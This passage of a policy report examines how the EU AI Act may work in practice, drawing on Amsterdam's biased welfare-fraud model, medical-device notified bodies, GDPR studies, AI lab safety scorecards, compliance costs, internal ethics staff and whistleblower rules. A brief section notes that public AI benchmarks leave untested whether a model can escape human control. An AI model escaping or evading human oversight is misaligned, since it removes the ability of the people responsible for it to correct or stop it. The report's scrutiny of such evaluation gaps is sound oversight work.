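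The AI Act closes part of the gap in New York's law. It covers the ranking tool no matter how much weight a recruiter gives the scores, and it places the main duties on the provider, the software firm that knows how the tool works. But providers in Europe will also decide whether an exemption applies to them, and an authority that waits for complaints will miss most discrimination, as New York's did. The Act doesn't make providers publish pass rates by group, which removes one reason to avoid testing but also prevents outsiders from repeating the work of Gerchick and colleagues in Europe.

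### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what the Act will require. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so Smart Check is a better test of the Act's approach than New York's one-page statistics.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. A flagged applicant could face demands for bank statements or a home visit, so the city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It therefore compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

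The city ran further tests for journalists, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
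| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Amsterdam then retrained the model. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. After the retraining, the gap almost disappeared. The city then stated in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

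In summer 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was no better than caseworkers at finding files with real problems. The bias had also reversed: women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it and €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

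More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably recommended too many investigations because its threshold was too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 96 of 800 men and 117 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which could have settled how much of the bias was due to chance.

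Here the assessments changed the product, and the pilot probably prevented harm because it led the city to drop the product. But the reviews before the pilot were wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission had all approved the project. The main opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The city dropped some variables, including age, on the council's advice. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, but the city went ahead.

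Applicants may not be better off without the model. The city went back to caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The Amsterdam case supports the AI Act's monitoring after launch more than its assessment before sale. The retrained model could well have passed a conformity assessment based on the city's tests. A commercial provider would also have weaker reasons to stop. Amsterdam had no sales to lose, and the politician responsible would have had to defend a biased model before the city council.

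### Notified bodies and medical devices

Most hiring tools will get no outside check, so it matters how much one would help. Notified bodies have checked medical devices for decades, and one of their worst failures involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and more than 400,000 women received them, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and inspected its factory several times, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though it had to act on signs of a problem.

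Checks before sale can also miss a defect even when nobody is hiding it. Some metal hip replacements shed particles into the surrounding tissue, and the damage became clear only after patients had been using them.

The EU responded by supervising the notified bodies that check medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, national authorities must review these bodies' assessments, and a notified body may not sell advice to a manufacturer about the device it is checking. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* describes more than a dozen pages of further requirements for notified bodies' staff and procedures. The AI Act has similar rules for its notified bodies.

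There is little evidence that the reform reduced injuries. According to the UK government's summary of the European Commission's evaluation, the rules are strengthening safety and performance, but at high and often disproportionate cost. The Commission acknowledges that limited data constrain its findings. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, argues that the current oversight is partly redundant because it has not led to proportionally more corrective actions. That doesn't establish redundancy, because corrective actions could also stay low if manufacturers fix more problems before sale or if the checks still miss them.

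A comparison with the United States, where a public authority reviews high-risk devices, is more informative about harm. In 2016 Hwang and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on 309 devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices that reached the EU first, 27% later had safety alerts or recalls, compared with 14% of those that reached the United States first. This difference suggests that the kind of outside check matters, although manufacturers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first because approval was easier there, and the study predates the reform.

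These findings apply directly to the AI that looks for tumours, which the same notified bodies assess. They also give reason to worry about self-assessment for the ranking tool, because a dishonest provider would not have to deceive an outside assessor before selling it.

### What the GDPR changed

Like the AI Act, the GDPR relies on companies to assess their own conduct under the threat of large fines, and economists have measured its effects better than those of most digital laws. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. After the law took effect in 2018, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable US firms and processed 15% less. A firm that holds less personal data has less to leak or misuse, but these figures don't measure how many people avoided harm.

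Other changes faded or were superficial. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites reduced their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising trackers, by about 15% in the week after the deadline, but vendor use returned to its earlier level by the end of that year. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) found that only 11.8% of the consent pop-ups it examined on popular British websites met minimal requirements based on European law. The pop-ups recorded people's choices, but their design had often steered people into those choices.

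The cloud evidence gives some reason to expect the AI Act to change products, since providers can be fined for a biased data set much as they can for careless data storage. The rebound in trackers suggests that January 2028 would be too early to check hiring tools, because companies may prepare for a deadline and then relax if fines don't follow. Researchers should repeat their measurements for at least a few years.

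### How well AI labs keep their safety promises

The Act has imposed duties on general-purpose model providers since August 2025, so these companies should offer more direct evidence about it. Outsiders have to rely mainly on what the companies publish, because the reports on how signatories apply the Code of Practice go to the AI Office.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published the newest broad assessment, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

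The companies did best on information sharing, where the highest grade was a B+. None scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that people might be unable to control. The panel found that companies had expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

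Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel also found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's pauses later that year.

Two earlier assessments used more detailed scoring. One of them, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, giving 0% when the document did not mention a practice and higher scores for detailed plans. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies follow them or how careful they are in practice.

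*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) came closer to measuring conduct. It scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown they were keeping the promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have legitimate reasons not to describe their security in detail. The AI Office can ask for that evidence confidentially, which is one advantage of a law over a voluntary promise.

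None of these assessments measured compliance with the Code of Practice. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed its safety chapter, both got an F on the index. The index uses different criteria from the Code, so the grades don't prove a breach, but they show that outside experts saw very little protection in what these signatories published.

A company can report its test results honestly and still leave major risks untested. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from public AI tests with the risks in the Code. The tests had no questions on some critical abilities to act autonomously, and a single test supplied 96.4% of the questions about bias. A company could therefore report tens of thousands of results without testing whether its model can escape human control. The AI Office should check which risks a company tested before it considers how many tests the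 company ran.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

Critics of mandatory assessment argue that it takes money away from improving products and drives out small firms. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The study behind the estimate put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A setup cost of €193,000 is about 1% of annual turnover for a firm with sales of €20 million and 39% for one with sales of €500,000. These estimates predate the final law and its relief for small firms.

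Such costs can fall unevenly, as they did under the GDPR. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared firms with more and less exposure to the law and estimated that it reduced exposed firms' profits by 8% on average. The loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were hardly affected. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that new app launches fell by half.

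Medical device makers reacted similarly. More than half of those in the EU have reduced their product ranges, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Delay is part of the burden. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which covers 41 of the 52 notified bodies, counts 25,978 applications and 13,953 certificates under the new regulation by the end of 2025. Yet notified bodies cut their assessment staff by 8% that year. They depend on fees, and they probably ran short of work because the EU had given manufacturers more time to apply. The AI Act's postponement could discourage notified bodies from hiring AI specialists in the same way.

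Withdrawing a product can help or harm the people it affects. Applicants may gain if a vendor withdraws a hiring tool because it can't show that the tool's scores predict good work, but patients are worse off if a hospital loses a useful device because its maker can't afford the certificate. Neither counts of withdrawn products nor the profit figures can distinguish these cases.

A firm's size is also a poor guide to how much harm its tools can do. A vendor with five employees can sell a ranking tool that rejects as many people as a large company's. The AI Omnibus gives small firms shorter forms, which save money at little risk to applicants, but smaller tests would put applicants at greater risk. Publicly funded sets of test CVs, with known qualifications and enough applicants from each group, would cut a small vendor's costs and let authorities compare its tool with others.

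## How legal duties change what internal teams can do

Even with a free set of test CVs, a vendor needs somebody to run the test and somebody with the power to act on a bad result. The AI Act relies on companies having such people. For the ranking tool, company staff will write the risk file, choose the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a pattern in the monitoring data counts as a serious incident. An authority will see what they have written only if it asks for it.

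Ethics staff also depend on the law. Most of them cannot stop a launch, so they need an argument that a product manager can't brush aside, and a legal duty is often the best one available. That argument loses much of its force if the authority never asks for the compliance file. The authority also needs these staff to have some power, because otherwise the file will be empty.

### The law as an argument inside the company

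Preparing for regulation changed what product teams worked on more than any other tactic that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about. One interviewee advised using the legal department as a referee, because a lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had set up whole teams to document models or correct unfairness in ad delivery because existing or expected laws required it.

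A legal duty gives internal teams a more concrete risk to show management than a forecast of harm to future job applicants, because an identifiable regulator can penalize the company. Deng and colleagues found that this argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. They also found that a law can help before it takes effect, since companies write policies, create jobs and set budgets in anticipation. The postponement of the high-risk rules therefore set back this work inside companies too. A specialist who had told management that bias tests were due in August 2026 had to tell them that the deadline had moved back sixteen months.

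The risk of a fine alone may not persuade management to delay a launch. Suppose that fixing the career-gap problem would delay the ranking tool by three months and lose €200,000 in sales each month. The total loss would be €600,000, which is also the maximum fine for a small firm with a turnover of €20 million. If management sees a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost of launching is €60,000, about the same as the sales lost in nine days of delay. The specialist would do better to point out that an authority can take the tool off the market, and that somebody in the firm has to sign the declaration of conformity.

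The evidence from finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, is less encouraging. In the few studies of these sectors that Deng and colleagues describe, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. With a legal duty in place, staff seem more likely to be listened to than to be given time and money.

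The law also influences which concerns get attention. Deng and colleagues compared four surveys and found that practitioners consistently ranked privacy first, while the ranking of fairness and transparency varied. They link privacy's high ranking to privacy regulation. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed someone whose team had moved from explaining AI decisions to legal compliance. This person said the team was now doing the right thing for the business and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

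The AI Act could lead companies to focus their ethics staff on the products with the most legal duties rather than those likely to do the most harm. For example, a company with one ethics specialist and two products, a hiring tool and a companion app for teenagers, will probably assign the specialist to the hiring tool. The app may do more harm, but few of the Act's duties apply to it.

### Two theories about what companies do with a vague law

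Legislators have been giving companies broad privacy duties, and leaving the details to company staff, for longer than they have done so for AI. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about the results.

In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that broad legal duties can strengthen internal teams. They interviewed US chief privacy officers whose peers regarded them as leaders. American privacy law was patchy, and the main federal regulator relied on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. The officers said this vagueness gave them authority, because executives could not look up the answer and had to rely on an expert. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their business units.

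Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013) then compared the United States with Germany, France and Spain. German law was more detailed than American law but also left much of the interpretation to companies. It required firms above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer who was legally protected against dismissal and had direct access to top management. French and Spanish officers worked under detailed rules on registration and data use, had less influence and concentrated on formalities. German officers said they could and did comply, while French and Spanish officers often said full compliance was impossible.

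In an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan gave the example of Yahoo, which in 2004 disclosed the identity of a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, to the Chinese government, which imprisoned him. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. They said the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources. Yahoo had also been through a congressional hearing, lawsuits and public condemnation, which may explain part of the change.

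The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a bleaker conclusion from US employment law. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, sets out her account step by step:

1. Legislators ban discrimination without defining it precisely.
2. Company lawyers and personnel managers treat the ban mainly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They create policies, training courses and complaint procedures, which other companies copy.
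4. Employees' complaints go through these procedures, so company staff decide in practice what the law means.
5. Judges begin to mention the procedures, then weigh them as evidence, and finally accept their existence as proof that the company obeyed the law.

Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the companies a law is meant to control end up shaping its meaning. The US Supreme Court contributed in *Faragher* (1998) when it let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures they provided.

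Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and sellers of compliance software, and watched product demonstrations. He found that companies used checklists, audits and paper trails in place of real protection, even though many privacy staff sincerely wanted to protect customers. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* gives more direct evidence of a gap between companies' stated policies and what they do. It examined more than 2,500 apps in Spain's Google Play store after the EU's Court of Justice struck down a data transfer arrangement with the United States in 2020, and found that the apps' privacy policies did not match where their data went.

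These findings conflict less than they seem to, because both theories hold that a vague law gives power to the staff who interpret it. They differ over what the staff can do with that power. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leading officers, mostly at large companies, and asked how they organised their work, so their study offers little evidence about ordinary firms or about how much privacy customers gained. They also doubted that companies would pursue aims that conflict with profit unless they faced strong campaign groups or a real risk of lawsuits. Differences in that pressure would explain why the same kind of law strengthens staff in one company and produces only paperwork in another.

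### What each theory predicts for AI

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and requires somebody to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If Bamberger and Mulligan's theory is right, this vague wording should make ethics specialists more valuable, because executives will need somebody to explain what it means for a hiring tool. Product teams would then consult the specialists earlier and give them more staff. But if the harmonised standards turn the wording into a long checklist, the theory predicts that the specialists will lose influence, as they did in France and Spain.

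Edelman and Waldman's theory predicts that a firm will choose an easy test and document it thoroughly, and that an understaffed authority will accept the documentation. The Act leaves some room for this because systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply, and because authorities must consider a company's organisational measures when they set a fine.

Symbolic compliance is more likely to satisfy a market surveillance authority than a court hearing a discrimination claim. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring does not depend on fault, so careful documentation would not excuse the employer in the cashier example. However, somebody has to bring a case before a court can rule.

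Researchers could test the two predictions after December 2027. The evidence would favor Bamberger and Mulligan's theory if companies consult specialists earlier and change more products before release, and Waldman's if files get longer while the gaps between groups stay the same. Deng and colleagues already see signs of symbolic compliance in AI work.

Ahlawat and colleagues want legislators to set more specific standards for accuracy and fairness in sensitive areas, with real penalties. But Bamberger and Mulligan's evidence from France and Spain suggests that specific rules can encourage box-ticking. Legislators could avoid this by specifying the result and leaving the method to the company.

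A US housing case shows how a legal settlement can set a target that product managers can't negotiate. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements. It had to build a system to narrow the difference, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of these advertisements by sex and for 81% by estimated race. Meta's engineers could choose their own technique, and an outside reviewer checked the figures. Such targets suit advertising better than hiring, where a difference between groups may have a legitimate reason.

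### What the Act gives internal staff

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to set out responsibilities in writing, which helps a specialist find out who must answer an objection. But the article does not give the specialist a veto, a reporting line to the board or protection against dismissal.

Other EU laws give such staff more protection than the AI Act does. A medical device manufacturer must have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, whom the company may not disadvantage for doing the job properly. Under the GDPR, many companies must appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management and whom the company may not dismiss or penalise for performing the role. At the firm that makes the ranking tool, the law may therefore protect the person who checks how the tool stores CVs, but it does not protect the person who checks whether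 the tool marks down mothers. Adding a similar rule to Article 17 would cost little and would fit what Bamberger and Mulligan found in Germany.

The Code of Practice does more for staff who work on the most capable models. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. They must also give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing power. A team still waiting for promised computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was, could now point to a commitment that the AI Office can ask about.

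### Protection for people who report a breach

Since August 2026, Article 87 has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. An employer may not dismiss them, demote them or give them a bad performance review for reporting. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered such treatment, the employer must prove it had another reason.

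Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which lets staff of model providers contact it anonymously. This could partly offset the Office's dependence on what companies choose to disclose, because an employee can tell officials which test result is missing from a report.

The protection has several gaps:

- It covers breaches of law. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch may describe something dangerous but legal.
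- A report about a model still in the laboratory may fall outside the Act, because of the exclusion for research before release.
- Going to the press carries protection only in limited circumstances, for instance when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. An outside evaluator such as METR is not an authority either, so the directive doesn't automatically protect employees who speak to one.
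- An engineer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract will probably struggle to use European employment protection.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly fills the last gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, even if the company has broken no rule. It does not cover someone who finds bias in a hiring tool.

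Article 87 will matter more for that person from December 2027, when the high-risk requirements apply. The whistleblower directive does not itself cover equality law, although some countries have extended their national rules to cover it. From that date, failing to examine the tool's data for bias will breach the AI Act, and an employee who reports the failure will have the directive's protection.

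### The American accord and the Illinois audits

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards.

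On 3 December, after its AI task force had met the companies, the White House announced that each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

The accord explicitly asks companies to have an internal team, which the AI Act does not. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, and breaking a promise to the White House carries no statutory fine. Open Magazine reports that the administration was considering making the commitments binding. Until it does, staff can remind executives of the company's public promise, which is useful but weaker than a lawyer's objection. Companies that already have safety groups could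 also meet the first deadline by renaming one of them.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

| Rule | What it offers internal staff | Binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17 | Written responsibilities | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 for hiring tools |
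| Code of Practice | Assigned roles and resources for systemic risk | No, but the duties behind it are | Duties since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 87 | Protection against retaliation | Yes | August 2026 |
| California's frontier law | Protection for certain safety staff | Yes | January 2026 |
| White House accord | A safety team, an outside auditor and board review | No | 31 December 2026 for the team and auditor |
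| Illinois law | A yearly outside audit | Yes, for large frontier developers | 2028 |

A yearly audit could help internal staff more than a single one if the auditor may read internal objections, because an executive who overrules a reviewer then has to expect an outsider to see the decision within a year. An auditor who sees only finished policies will reward good paperwork, as Edelman's theory predicts. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law helps the specialist at a small software firm who thinks the ranking tool is unfair, so that person will have to rely on the AI Act and on an authority that reads the file.
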